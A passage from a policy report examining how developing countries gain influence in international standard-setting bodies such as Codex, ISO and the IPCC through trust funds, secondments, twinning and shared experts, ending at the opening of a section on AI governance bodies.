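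In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote, and the EU asked for a secret ballot. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), members agreed to a secret ballot by 92 to 41, agreed to proceed by 68 to 64, and adopted the limits on the growth-promoting drug by 69 to 67. The final vote would have been tied if one supporter had switched sides. Seven members abstained, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

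Developing states must have supplied much of the majority that adopted Codex's ractopamine limits, since only about 30 high-income countries were outside the EU. *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012), from the trade site The Cattle Site, lists Brazil, Costa Rica, Ghana and the Philippines among the supporters. Because the ballot was secret, no one can check how these countries voted or whether pressure from Washington or Brussels affected the result.

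In this vote, Ghana counted for as much as the United States, and the EU lost despite its large market. But members could only accept or reject the limits the panel had recommended. They could not adopt a limit for lung, or one based on African diets, because the panel had recommended neither. A state needs data to influence which limits Codex members vote on.

The choice of what the panel studies is a third point of influence. At the same 2012 meeting, the EU and others tried to keep zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle, off JECFA's work list. They argued that an evaluation would waste money because the EU would block any consensus on the result. The Commission listed the drug anyway, after FAO's legal counsel advised that it met the usual criteria. In November 2023, members adopted limits for it by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards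 on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023).

### Small islands and the 1.5°C goal

Getting a subject onto the agenda takes less technical capacity, and some very small states have been good at it. Small island states have few climate modellers, but through the Alliance of Small Island States they spent years pressing for a warming limit of 1.5°C instead of 2°C. The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits governments to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C, and the conference that adopted it invited the IPCC to write a special report on that level of warming. The small island states had thus helped to choose the subject of the report, which the IPCC published in 2018.

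The islands benefited from the consensus rule in the climate talks, which gives a group of small states some leverage because any state can object. By 2015 many larger countries, including EU members, also backed the 1.5°C goal, so the islands were not solely responsible for its adoption. Weiler's finding on vulnerability fits the idea that exposure to harm gives a state moral authority, but it does not directly measure the islands' influence, because the index also rates Germany and China as fairly vulnerable. The islands also did not rely on small teams alone. *How Many at the Table?* cites evidence that small and island states have deliberately enlarged their climate delegations.

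Research on the UN suggests the islands are not a special case. *Who Sets the Agenda?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, found that small states have an important channel of influence early in policymaking, when the issues they raise reflect their priorities better than those they raise later. It attributes this to what it calls diplomatic capital. Lehigh University describes a book project on the same argument by Arias, who compiled 21,159 entries on UN ambassadors and their deputies from 1946 to 2018 and interviewed diplomats from more than 50 countries. A small state can afford to keep one capable ambassador in place for years, even if it cannot staff every committee.

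A coalition works less well when its members' interests differ or when the dispute is over a measurement. Island states all lose from rising seas, but food exporters and importers in the same region may want opposite residue limits, and neither can argue for a particular figure without data. Someone in the coalition also has to do the technical work for the rest.

### Matching the remedy to the obstacle

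A state needs capacity to influence standards that depend on measurements, such as residue limits and test methods. It can share the work with its neighbours, but someone has to produce the evidence early enough for the experts to use it. Capacity matters less for proposing a subject or voting down a text. It is also not enough to secure a drafting role, as India's small share of ISO posts suggests, or to change a limit that a panel has already set, as China found with ractopamine.

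Where states lack capacity, the useful remedies are laboratories, diet surveys and salaries for specialists who stay in the job. Weiler's results suggest that paying airfares for more delegates will do little once a state can cover the meetings it needs. Money also doesn't offset the bargaining power of a large market, but equal votes and coalitions can, although an importer as large as the EU can still keep its own stricter rule after losing a vote.

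Low-income countries probably leave some ISO seats empty because they have little at stake. They hold a much larger share of the places on food and agriculture committees than on information technology ones. Low stakes cannot explain their limited participation in Codex, since nearly all the low-income governments that answered the 2002 survey said they took part less than they should. Paying a state to attend a committee it has good reason to skip would waste its officials' time. Helping it choose the one or two committees that matter to it would be more useful.

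When rules and networks are the obstacle, the body itself has to change. It can announce new work before members have settled the main ideas, hold drafting meetings in more than one language, and reserve some convenorships for countries that have never held one. It can also publish its experts' timetable well in advance, so that a state planning a two-year residue trial knows when the results are due.

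## What have participation trust funds achieved?

When Codex surveyed governments in 2002, most developing countries blamed a lack of money for their small part in its work. Donors have mostly responded with participation trust funds, which pool money to help poorer states take part in a body's work. Governments give voluntarily, an international organisation holds the money, and countries qualify largely on the basis of national income. Some funds cover little more than flights and hotels, while others also pay for training and for work in the home country between meetings. Support usually lasts for a set number of years.

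The first Codex trust fund, from 2004 to 2015, mainly paid for travel. The second, from 2016, tried to strengthen the national offices that delegates report to, and ran out of money in 2025.

### Travel money, 2004 to 2015

Members disagreed about who should benefit from the first fund before it had spent anything. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *FAO/WHO Trust Fund for Participation of Developing Countries in Codex Standard-Setting Procedures* describes a lengthy debate in July 2003, when the planning group brought its eligibility rules to the Commission. A number of delegations objected to the World Bank's list of countries, which they thought misrepresented their situation and discriminated against some of them. Others wanted the money to go essentially to the least developed countries. Wim van Eck, who chaired the group, said it had tried to balance the sometimes conflicting wishes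 of donors and recipients, and admitted that there was no clear-cut solution.

Middle-income food exporters are often the best placed to use a seat, because they have laboratories and products to sell, but they are also the most able to pay their own way. The poorest countries need the money most but may have nobody at home to prepare the delegate.

Delegations also disagreed about private money. Some wanted grants from philanthropic foundations whose work did not conflict with Codex's aims, but several non-governmental organisations strongly opposed the idea. A WHO committee recommended against accepting company money until it was clear how much governments would give, but left open accepting a small share later. The organisers needed US$500,000 before they could invite applications, and the fund started work the following year.

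Over its twelve years, the Codex Trust Fund paid for 2,359 participants from developing and transition countries to attend Codex meetings, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*. That is just under 200 trips a year, or about one per Codex member, although not every member was eligible. The fund also trained more than 1,100 or more than 1,200 people, as the page gives both figures.

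Attendance did rise in the fund's early years. Slorach and colleagues found that by 2006–2008 the share of developing members attending a typical general committee had gone up by eight to ten percentage points. By a rough calculation, the fund was large enough to explain this. If Codex had 140 developing members and held ten general committee meetings a year, the rise meant 11 to 14 more countries at each meeting. With one person from each, that is 110 to 140 more trips a year, and the fund paid for 200.

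So the fund could account for the whole increase, but the calculation cannot show that it did. Some governments that used the fund would have sent people without it. Others may have attended more often because food exports had become more important to them.

Counting trips also doesn't measure what delegates did at the meetings. According to an FAO paper for a 2010 conference of Latin American and Caribbean governments, several delegations had asked for an analysis of the fund's impact on developing countries' participation, not only participation statistics.

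Evaluators studied the fund's functioning and results between June 2014 and February 2015 to help FAO, WHO and Codex members decide what should follow it, according to WHO (2025). The fund was still running, so they could not observe whether attendance held up after it closed, and could at best look at countries whose support had stopped earlier. Finding out whether the travel money had a lasting effect requires attendance records from 2016 onwards, when recipients had to pay for their own tickets or apply to a new fund with different aims.

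The first fund also had little to do with the science behind Codex limits. Van Eck told the Commission in 2003 that one strand of the plan, which members might have thought included the expert panels, was meant only to help developing countries take part in drafting standards.

### From tickets to national offices

By 2005 some members were asking for the fund to support more than attendance, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *FAO/WHO Project and Trust Fund for Enhanced Participation in Codex*. Evaluators in 2002 had also thought that national capacity might matter more than travel, and FAO and WHO adopted this view for the second fund. Its founding document, WHO's *Codex Trust Fund-2* (2015), built on a proposal that all Codex member countries had agreed to, but the agreement did not oblige any of them to pay for it.

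The organisers wanted US$3.3 million a year for 12 years, about US$40 million in total, so that they could support every eligible country at least once. Countries applied alone or in groups, and successful applicants received help for up to three years. According to a call for applications republished by the grants website fundsforNGOs, the money could pay for training, help with writing working procedures, and short-term support in preparing technical documents. It could also pay for coaching, in which a recognised expert worked with officials before, during and after a session of one committee. A project could send at most two delegates to Codex meetings.

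This approach addressed several of the steps between holding a seat and influencing the text. In July 2025, for example, Zambian officials and companies learned to use Codex's electronic working tools. The same month, trainers from East African countries met in Zanzibar for three days to study how to generate data and submit it to Codex. Such a course is useful to a country that has a laboratory and a food survey but does not know the required format, though it cannot help much if nobody has collected the samples.

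By the end, the fund had started 43 projects involving 62 countries, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund*. Codex reports that low- and middle-income countries then participated more in committees, proposed more work, presented national positions and submitted data, but it gives no figures for these gains. Most of the published evidence comes from accounts of individual countries, such as Burkina Faso and the Maldives, and an organisation that depends on donations has good reason to publish the encouraging ones.

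### The large cardamom standard

The clearest success traced to the fund is a standard for large cardamom, a smoky spice grown mainly in the eastern Himalayas. Bhutan, India and Nepal are its key producers and exporters. In 2019 they began the fund's first group project, which trained Bhutanese and Nepali officials until 2023 in subjects such as leadership and risk analysis. At the project's closing meeting in Thimphu, the participants realised that they could propose Codex work themselves, and Bhutan decided to propose the standard.

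Bhutan chaired the electronic working group that wrote the draft, with India and Nepal as co-chairs. The spice committee agreed on the text in October 2025, and the Commission adopted it in July 2026, as Tomorrow's Food and Feed reports. Bhutan thus went through nearly every step the fund wanted to support, from a national position to a drafting role and a finished text.

Dechen Wangmo, the Bhutanese food-safety official who chaired the group, said in an interview for Codex Alimentarius' *CAC48 / Coming soon* that the project gave Bhutan the knowledge and confidence to propose the standard. Wangmo said the country had moved from passive participant to leader. Wangmo was well placed to know, but Codex conducted the interview when the fund was in financial trouble and ended it by asking for a message to donors.

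India, however, had the experience and the commercial motive to propose a large cardamom standard without the fund. It was the project's lead country and gave the other two sustained technical guidance, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund strengthens regional capacity in South Asia* (2025). It has also worked with the fund since 2012 as a donor and training provider. India hosts the spice committee, and an Indian announcement, reprinted as TaxTMI's *Standards for Large Cardamom, Coriander and Vanilla Finalised by India-Hosted Codex Committee* (2026), presented the standard as a boost to India's exports.

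The fund therefore deserves more credit for Bhutan's role than for the standard's existence. Without the project, Codex might well have adopted a similar text some years earlier or later, with India as chair. It is much less likely that Bhutan would have chaired the drafting. We don't know whether Bhutan's chairing changed the wording.

Large cardamom was also a favourable case. The three main producers worked together, and few other countries had a strong reason to object. A quality standard for a spice needs less laboratory evidence than a limit on a toxin, so Bhutan did not have to persuade a scientific panel. At the same session, Codex adopted a vanilla standard without the labelling rule that Madagascar wanted, although Madagascar had a great deal at stake. The cardamom project shows that training and a neighbour's help can enable a small state to propose a standard successfully, but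 it is weak evidence of how Bhutan would fare in a dispute with large importers over a numerical limit.

The standard came three years after the training ended in 2023. An evaluator who visited Thimphu at the end of the training would have found some confident officials and, at most, a proposal. Some of the other 42 projects may therefore still produce similar results, although their officials will now have to work without the fund's support.

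### The shortfall of 2025

The second fund depended entirely on donors. By mid-2025 it had what Codex called "serious financial constraints", according to Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025). It could finish some projects, but several others had to pause and no new ones could start. That November, the Codex Executive Committee recognised that the fund was being phased out and recommended that the Commission encourage members to consider how eligible countries could now get support, as Codex Alimentarius' *CCEXEC89 / The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission* reports. The fund had lasted just under 10 of its planned 12 years.

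The same shortage of money affected the panels that recommend Codex limits. JECFA, the panel on additives and contaminants, relies mainly on voluntary contributions that government agencies make to WHO on top of their countries' membership fees. When those contributions fell, JECFA cut its October 2025 meeting to a single subject, arsenic, and put off an evaluation of dioxins. WHO also postponed a meeting on veterinary drug residues. JECFA's secretariat said the panel might have to assess fewer additives and hold shorter or less frequent meetings.

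These cuts reduce the value of the training that the fund already paid for. A country that has learned to collect and submit data gains nothing from that training until a panel meets to consider its data. Richer states also have to wait, but they can rely on their own risk assessments in the meantime. In a 2024 survey, low- and middle-income countries reported using Codex texts more than high-income countries, which often treated them as secondary references (Food Safety News, *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve*, 2025).

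No fund of similar size had replaced the old one by the summer of 2026. FAO's members had approved an extra US$500,000 for the Codex Secretariat in the 2026–27 budget, but FAO said the money would go to reactivated committees, faster publication and digital systems. Spread over two years, the increase is less than a tenth of what the trust fund had sought, and none of it is set aside for poorer members' participation.

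Regional organisations and individual governments have taken on some of the work. According to Codex news items published by FAO, officials from Arab countries met twice to prepare for the July 2026 session. The Gambia, which coordinates the African region in Codex, gathered African ambassadors in Geneva to build political support for food safety. In December 2025, South Korea's food ministry hosted a training event with the trust fund. Such efforts cost donors little and can help neighbours agree on a common position, but they don't pay for laboratories or officials' salaries.

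### How the IPCC's fund differs

The IPCC also runs on voluntary contributions from governments, but its trust fund covers the panel's general costs as well as travel for authors and delegates from developing and transition countries. The fund spends about US$9 million a year. It has shrunk by roughly 30 per cent in recent years because the United States stopped paying and other countries gave unevenly, according to e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, expected the money to cover the reports planned up to 2029, although some worst-case scenarios carried financial risks.

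Because the IPCC pools its money, a donor that stops contributing also weakens reports that its own government uses. Rich members had no such reason to keep the Codex fund going, because host countries pay for Codex committees and the meetings could continue without the fund, though with fewer people from poorer states. The disadvantage of pooling is that when the budget shrinks, travel support competes with everything else the IPCC does, and the people who depend on that support have the least say over the budget.

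Paying for travel also leaves many of an author's problems unsolved. Poor internet connections and limited library access hampered some authors in the Sixth Assessment, and a plane ticket fixes neither. The journeys can also be exhausting, since someone from a Pacific island or an inland African city may need several flights each way for a meeting that lasts less than a week. Paying for a computer and good broadband would help authors during the months of drafting between meetings. The fund would have to decide who owned the equipment and whether an employer should have provided it, but these are minor problems compared with losing an author.

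Broadband would not replace travel. Developing-country authors in Working Group I were less positive about online drafting than their colleagues, and authors build some of the trust that gives them influence in a chapter team by meeting in person. A reasonable fund would pay for both broadband and travel, and perhaps for fewer but longer meetings.

### Grants for projects: the Standards and Trade Development Facility

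FAO, WHO, the WTO, the World Bank and the World Organisation for Animal Health founded the Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF) to help developing countries meet international standards for food safety and for animal and plant health. It funds projects and gives smaller grants to prepare them. Unlike participation trust funds, it is mainly concerned with safe trade, but its projects can still strengthen a country's voice in Codex when they produce data or trained staff.

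For example, its working group approved two preparation grants in mid-2026. One will help six African countries, including Ghana, Kenya and Zambia, use data on pesticide residues to decide where they most need biological alternatives to pesticides. The other will examine what is needed before Bolivia and Peru can export stingless bee honey from the Amazon. Members thought the honey work could produce scientific evidence for Codex.

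Demand far exceeds what the STDF can fund. It received a record 398 applications between November 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Summary Report* (2026). The secretariat judged 48 of them eligible or potentially eligible and brought 15 to the working group, less than 4 per cent of all applications. The group approved 14 grants in all of 2025, according to the STDF's annual report (2026).

The STDF is in better financial health than the Codex fund was, but it has the same weakness. It received about US$7.3 million from nine donors between January and mid-November 2025, according to the STDF (2026) report of its November meeting. Its 2026 plan needed US$7.1 million for new work and other activities. By 10 June it had US$2.8 million free to spend and expected another US$2.4 million from existing pledges, leaving a gap of US$1.9 million, more than a quarter of the plan. New contributions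 tend to be small. New Zealand's first contribution was NZ$300,000, and Germany is giving €150,000 in 2026, according to WTO's *Germany contributes EUR 150,000 to promote safe agricultural trade in developing countries* (2026).

The STDF has the advantage of checking what happened after its projects ended. Its rules call for a later evaluation of half of all completed projects where possible, and in 2026 it chose three to evaluate, in southern Africa, Asia and Uganda. An early example, the STDF (2007) evaluation of the "Training for Trainers" project, found that participants and their institutions continued to benefit after the training ended. It also concluded that lasting results need sustained training and good governance. This evaluation covers only one project, but Codex's country stories do not provide this kind of evidence.

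### Who pays, for how long and on whose terms

All three funds rely on governments that can stop giving at any time. The alternative is assessed funding, in which every member pays a share fixed by a formula. The sums are small enough for this to be practical. The UN's scale, which FAO and WHO use as the basis for their own, runs from 0.001 per cent for the smallest economies to 22 per cent for the largest payer. If members had split the Codex fund's US$3.3 million a year using that scale, the largest payer would have owed US$726,000 and the smallest US$33.

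Assessed contributions are steadier than donations but not guaranteed. A government can pay late or leave the organisation, as the United States did with WHO. Members also have to agree the budget, and funding for poorer states' participation would compete with programmes whose supporters are better organised. Still, a budget line lets a national office know several years ahead that it can pay a salary, which an annual donation cannot do. The most realistic arrangement may be to fund a core of participation from assessed contributions and particular projects from donations. Governments setting up a fund for an AI body would face the same choice.

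Deciding when support should end is difficult. A government may never put the work into its own budget if support is open-ended, but if support ends too soon, the trained official moves to another job and the country starts again. The second Codex fund limited support to three years, although the cardamom standard took seven years from the start of the project. The limit worked for Bhutan partly because India was still there to help. A country without such a neighbour might need a smaller grant for longer, on condition that its government does something in return, such as keeping the Codex post filled.

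In June 2026 the STDF's members discussed other limits and leaned towards stopping countries with a current national project from applying for another, while still letting them join regional ones. This would spread the money more evenly, since some countries have had much more than others, but it would also interrupt the sustained effort that the 2007 evaluation recommended. Members did not agree on limiting national applications from upper-middle-income countries. Some wanted to concentrate on poorer countries, while others argued that better-off applicants produce ideas everyone can use and could be asked to pay more of the cost.

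Donors can also influence how a fund spends its money. They take part in the STDF's decisions alongside its founding organisations and developing-country experts. The chair now uses online polls of these groups to help identify a consensus. At the June meeting, FAO questioned how the polls would handle conflicts of interest, because a founding organisation can help rank a proposal that it would be paid to carry out. The chair asked members in that position to stay out of the discussion unless called on.

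The Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Joint Nordic Evaluation of Contributions to Trust Funds*, which looked at trust funds in general, found that the Nordic countries exercised influence through funding, policy talks and earmarking (reserving money for a chosen purpose). Earmarking is not necessarily harmful, since a donor may insist on a data survey that a ministry would otherwise have dropped in favour of more foreign trips. But an importing country that pays for a survey of the crops it buys has an interest in the limit based on that survey, so the recipient should at least choose the subject and own the data.

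The Nordic evaluation also found that weak reporting of outcomes made it hard to judge whether trust funds were good value. For participation funds, Codex's public meeting reports already contain much of the necessary information. Someone could use them to compare the 62 countries in the second fund, for several years after their support ended, with similar countries that never received any. The comparison would be imperfect because keener governments are more likely to apply, but it would cost far less than a single three-year project.

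## Can secondments, twinning and shared experts do what travel money cannot?

A travel grant pays for a week at a meeting, but most of the work happens between meetings. Reviewers sent more than 136,000 comments on the IPCC's Fifth Assessment, according to *Chapter scientists in the IPCC AR5* (Schulte-Uebbing, Hansen and colleagues, 2015). The chapter teams had to answer each one in writing, an average of about 164 replies for each of some 830 authors and review editors, on top of the reading and drafting.

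Someone who already has a full-time job needs help with this work or fewer texts to cover. Officials can learn a body's methods by working inside it, an experienced standards body can train a newer one, a foundation can pay for assistants, and neighbouring states can divide the subjects among themselves.

### Officials on loan to the World Bank

A secondment places an employee of one institution inside another for a period. The World Bank's Voice Secondment Program is a well-documented example designed for poorer states, although the Bank is a lender and not an expert body. The Bank's board set up the programme in 2004 to give those states more say in the Bank's decisions. According to the World Bank's *Masterclass in Collaboration* (2026), 30 mid-career officials a year now spend six months in Washington, working on projects in the Bank's units. The programme has taken 462 people from 130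 countries, an average of one person per country about every six years.

Under the World Bank's *Sample Cover Note from the EDs' Offices to Constituents* (2026), the home agency keeps paying the official's salary, while the Bank covers an economy flight, housing, a living allowance and limited health insurance, which excludes chronic illness and pregnancy. Each country may nominate one person, whose work should already involve the Bank and who should speak reasonable English. The Bank expects the official to stay at the home agency for two years afterwards and warns that it will enforce this strictly.

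A ministry lends a specialist for six months and should get at least two years of better-informed work in return. This is a good exchange if a colleague can cover the job. The Bank's list of costs includes nothing for a replacement, so a ministry with only one person on the subject has to leave the work undone or turn the offer down.

The seconded officials learn how the Bank designs and approves projects, and the Bank expects them to brief their ministers better for its main meetings. Mohamed Samir, a secondee from the Comoros, urged the Bank to see small states as "genuine sources of knowledge", not only as recipients of aid. These accounts come from the Bank and from people about to graduate from the programme, so they are evidence of satisfaction with it, not of later influence.

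It is harder to tell how many secondees stay in their home agencies. The World Bank's *VSP Newsletter 2nd Edition* attributes part of the programme's success to a high retention rate, and the Bank says former secondees have become finance ministers, chief economists and permanent secretaries. Others have joined the Bank's board as advisers. The Bank also runs a longer scheme, of up to four years, open to academics and companies as well as officials. According to the World Bank's *Global Secondment Program*, this scheme is often a "pre-recruitment step", so a government that uses it may be helping the Bank to hire its specialist.

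Officials who leave for an international institution sometimes return. The Bretton Woods Project's *Revolving doors* (2012) found that 20 per cent of finance ministers in the 47 sub-Saharan African countries funded by the World Bank had previously worked for the Bank or the International Monetary Fund. Of these, 77 per cent had entered government within a year of leaving. The figures suggest that time in an international institution can help a career at home. But they cover former employees, not secondees, and leave out everyone who stayed abroad, so a ministry can't use them to estimate its chances of getting a particular official back. Critics of the Bank may worry more about those who do return, if they bring the Bank's outlook with them.

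Standards bodies have used the same method on a smaller scale. By 2006, the Standards Council of Canada had hosted and trained an officer from Saint Lucia's standards bureau (ISO, 2007). A few months in a body that runs ISO committees is probably more useful than a general course for an official who will sit on them.

### When rich governments lend staff free

Loans of staff can also widen the gap between rich and poor states. In the 1990s the UN took on more and more "gratis personnel", people whom governments lent it for free, as its tasks grew and its budget shrank. In October 1996 these included 141 military officers in its peacekeeping department, 112 people in the commission disarming Iraq and 87 in the war crimes tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda (United Nations, 1997). Developed countries supplied 80 per cent of all gratis personnel.

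Cost explains much of this imbalance. Governments paid the 124 officers at peacekeeping headquarters about $12.5 million a year in salaries, or roughly $100,000 each. The UN had a trust fund to sponsor officers from developing countries, but by then it had paid for only four people, from three countries.

Most of the lent staff remained employees of their governments. The UN Charter's ban on taking instructions from governments did not formally apply to them, although those who signed an agreement with the UN took on similar duties. The UN usually accepted the people it was offered without checking their qualifications. Supporting them cost the UN about 20 per cent of what their governments spent on them, and more when it had to set up new offices. The UN charged governments 13 per cent towards this, which some refused to pay.

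Conrad Mselle, who chaired the UN's budget advisory committee, warned that lending staff to the UN could in the long run distort "the equality of Member States". The Netherlands, speaking for the EU, replied that lent staff were a voluntary contribution, generally made at the General Assembly's request, according to a United Nations meeting record. The Secretary-General said, however, that the UN could not have carried out several recent mandates on time without them.

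In September 1997 the General Assembly ruled that the UN could accept gratis personnel only temporarily, and only for specialised skills it lacked or urgent help with new tasks. According to the United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997), 204 were still serving that November, 130 of them in peacekeeping. The Secretary-General wanted until the end of 1999 to replace them, because a sudden withdrawal would have seriously damaged the peacekeeping department's work.

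Developing countries pressed for a faster end to the use of gratis personnel. The Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible* reports that the Assembly's budget committee agreed to replace them with regular staff by February 1999. In May 1998 Uganda had complained of a growing tendency to undermine the Assembly's limits (United Nations, 1998).

Any expert body that is short of money, including an AI safety institute that invites foreign staff, will be tempted in the same way to accept specialists whose governments pay all their costs. Those governments are usually rich. The World Bank's programme avoids part of the problem by reserving places for low- and middle-income countries and paying the costs of living abroad. The UN's budget advisers suggested limiting the share of lent staff in any one unit. An expert body could apply such a limit to the staff who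 prepare its drafts.

### Twinning in ISO

Twinning pairs an experienced national standards body with a less experienced one, so that the junior partner learns by doing part of the work. ISO offers four types in its 2019 guidance:

| Type | What the junior partner does |
|---|---|
| Participating members | Takes part in a committee, while the senior partner alerts it to each vote and explains how to build a national position |
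| Convenors | Follows particular projects in a working group and runs all or part of a meeting when the convenor asks |
| Chair and vice-chair | Follows particular projects, helps to update the committee's business plan and chairs sessions when the chair asks |
| Secretariats | Prepares documents, helps to manage projects, reports to plenary meetings and stands in for the committee manager at regional and national ones |

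The senior partner keeps ultimate responsibility for any convenorship, chair or secretariat that it shares. A twinning agreement lasts at most five years, and ISO does not allow renewals. Neither partner has to fund the other. ISO warns members not to use twinning to collect more leadership posts.

ISO has also tried to protect the junior partner's independence by forbidding either partner to vote on the other's behalf and saying that neither should expect the other's support. These rules protect the junior partner's vote better than its judgment. An official who learns about a ballot from the senior partner, along with that partner's views, may adopt those views because there is no time to form others.

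Before applying for twinning, the junior body has to assess whether it is ready. ISO looks for a way of gathering national views, money for travel, good English and an expert whose employer agrees. To share a convenorship, chair or secretariat, the body must already participate in the committee. Twinning therefore suits a country that has a working standards body but little leadership experience. If a body is not ready, ISO advises it to first observe a committee for up to a year and take a training course.

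ISO's discussion groups proposed a task force on twinning in 2006, but by 2019 ISO still called the number of cases relatively low and thought it had probably not promoted the idea enough. ISO says many of the projects succeeded, though participants reported poor communication, weak computer skills and English, a shortage of money, and staff who changed jobs partway through. Ghana's standards body paired with the Dutch one. In ISO's *Twinning is winning*, Prudence Asamoah-Bonti of the Ghana Standards Authority says that Ghana's project management improved a lot and that it learned how to run national committees.

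The main purpose of sharing a convenorship, chair or secretariat is for the junior partner to later hold one alone, but neither brochure names a partner that did. Some may have, but twinning has not changed the overall pattern, since OECD members still held most of ISO's leadership posts in 2023.

Codex is a more encouraging example, although nobody called it twinning. Bhutan led the drafting of the large cardamom standard with India's help and held the responsibility itself, which ISO's junior partners never do. The subject was easy, which made the arrangement less risky, and ISO could try the same with standards that few members dispute.

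### Paid assistants for IPCC authors

Some IPCC authors have always had assistants, but until the Fifth Assessment they needed a grant or government money to hire one, and the authors who could were usually from developed countries. For that assessment, Working Groups II and III recruited Chapter Scientists, mostly students and early-career researchers, to help any chapter team that wanted one. The Chapter Scientists managed references, checked numbers and gathered the replies to reviewers' comments. Some joined through an open call for volunteers willing to give at least a third of their working time for two and a half years. Coordinating lead authors with funds hired the others directly.

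Schulte-Uebbing and colleagues, themselves former Chapter Scientists, surveyed all 59 Chapter Scientists and received 38 replies. Three-quarters of the respondents came from developed countries. People from developing and transition countries made up seven of the 13 volunteers but only two of the 25 paid assistants. More than half of the paid assistants worked at least 14 hours a week, while about two-thirds of the volunteers worked fewer than six. The scheme gave more chapters some help, but authors whose institutes could pay still got the most, because a paid assistant usually worked at the same institute as the coordinating lead author.

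Working Group I decided against an official scheme for assistants, partly out of concern about balance and fairness. Of its 19 coordinating lead authors who answered a question about this, 11 had assistants anyway, so the decision did not make access to assistants more equal.

Pay also didn't keep people in the job. Only half of the paid assistants stayed for the whole assessment, compared with 85 per cent of the volunteers, and most of those who left had found another post. The numbers are small, and volunteers who gave up early may have been less likely to answer the survey. Authors were very positive about the help. Joyashree Roy, an Indian economist who led a chapter, said the assistant's literature searches and consistency checks had greatly improved the chapter.

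For the Seventh Assessment, 57 Chapter Scientists will receive stipends, equipment and travel money for four years. All come from developing or transition countries, and the scheme is meant to support coordinating lead authors from those countries. Wellcome, a British health research foundation, funds it, and the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste runs it with the InterAcademy Partnership. According to ICTP's *Global Climate Excellence*, more than 5,000 people applied, so about one in 90 won a place. The 57 scientists come from 28 countries, and almost half are from Asia.

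The large number of applications suggests that poorer countries have plenty of young scientists who would do this work if someone paid them, and that the shortage is of money rather than qualified people. The scheme could also give authors from poorer universities a larger part in the drafting, since a coordinating lead author controls little of the text if a colleague with three assistants writes most of it. But an assistant cannot replace the author's own judgement of the evidence, and an author with a heavy teaching load may also need the university to release time. Slade and colleagues recommend that the IPCC's secretariat work with institutions in developing countries on ways to free up authors' time.

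ICTP expects some of the 57 to become lead authors of later reports, but the IPCC will not choose those authors for several years, so nobody can yet say whether the plan works. Credit is a more immediate problem. In the Sixth Assessment, some Chapter Scientists contributed as much as lead authors, but the IPCC generally left them off the author list and out of the citation. Scientists who need publications to win a permanent job will be at a disadvantage if four years of work leaves little record. Some people objected to listing Chapter Scientists as authors because authors who could afford an assistant could then secure authorship for that person. That objection is weaker when a foundation selects the assistants through an open competition and pays them.

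The IPCC's most influential support staff work in its technical support units, which organise the drafting for each working group. In practice, the government of the developed-country co-chair hosts and pays for each unit. In the Sixth Assessment, some of the staff worked alongside the developing-country co-chairs instead, and some of those co-chairs' governments paid for them. Staff in the units edited the reports and in some cases wrote parts of them, so these posts offered unusually close experience of how an assessment is produced.

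The units close when each assessment ends, and few of their staff stay on for the next. A country that pays for such a post should plan what the person will do afterwards. Minal Pathak, who worked in one of the units, was at Ahmedabad University in India when Slade and colleagues published their article in 2024. A government could ask someone in that position to train the next group of nominees at little cost.

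### One expert for several states

Neighbouring states can gain time without hiring anyone if they stop duplicating each other's work. Suppose ten countries each have one Codex official with 1,600 working hours a year, and 20 committees and working groups matter to all of them. An official who follows every group has 80 hours for each. If each official instead covers two groups on behalf of all ten countries, that rises to 800. Even if the officials spend a quarter of their time agreeing common positions, each group gets 600 hours, more than seven times the original 80. The figures are invented, but the gain is large under most assumptions as long as the countries want roughly the same things.

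Traill and colleagues recommended in 2002 that Codex encourage regional groups to develop common positions and let one country speak for several. A regional organisation such as the African Union could go further and employ specialists for its members, so that members would not lose expertise when a ministry reassigned its only official. Members would need to fund this steadily, which is harder to secure than their agreement to the idea.

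States that share a representative each give up some of their own voice. A common position on a residue limit may set a figure that suits the region's biggest exporter, and the official who negotiates it will know that country's farms best. A small state that disagrees has to contradict its own representative, with no specialist of its own to support the objection.

Sharing a delegate also carries a risk that depends on how the body counts members. Traill and colleagues proposed that Codex define consensus as no formal objection by more than one member present at the meeting, and decide votes by two-thirds of those present and voting. Under these rules, five states relying on one delegate would count as a single objection, too few to block consensus, and in a vote they would lose four of their five votes. Codex approved the ractopamine limits in 2012 by a margin of two votes. States that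 share a specialist should therefore still each send someone to vote, such as a diplomat already posted nearby. They could also let any member of the group record a different view.

### The step each remedy repairs

| Remedy | Steps it helps with most | Who supplies the time | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment into the body | Preparing a position; following up at home | Home ministry, with the host paying living costs | The ministry loses the specialist for months, or for good |
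| Twinning as participating members | Preparing a position | Both standards bodies | The junior partner may follow the senior one's views |
| Twinning for a convenorship, chair or secretariat | Holding a drafting role | Both standards bodies | The junior partner may never hold the role alone |
| Paid Chapter Scientists | Drafting; holding a drafting role | A foundation or the author's institute | The assistant may leave early or get little credit |
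| Shared regional expert | Preparing a position; drafting | Several states | Each state gives up some of its own voice |

Secondments, twinning and shared experts do not produce data, so a country that lacks field trials or diet surveys should pay for those before it sends an official abroad for six months.

The remedies work best in combination. A state could second an official to learn how a body works, then have the same person share a convenorship. Neighbours could cover the subjects the official no longer has time for. This combination only works if the official stays in the job. The World Bank tries to ensure this with its two-year rule, and ISO asks partners to agree at the start who will take part throughout. Training two people is safer, because the country doesn't have to start again if one leaves.

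## Which AI bodies include developing states, and what can those members do?

As of late 2026, no global body sets a binding capability threshold for AI. A few companies, the European Union and the American and British governments decide when a model needs extra safeguards, each by its own method. China is the only developing state with both leading AI developers and binding rules for them. Other developing states belong to new international bodies that advise on AI, compare ways of testing it or train specialists.

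### Who decides that a model is dangerous

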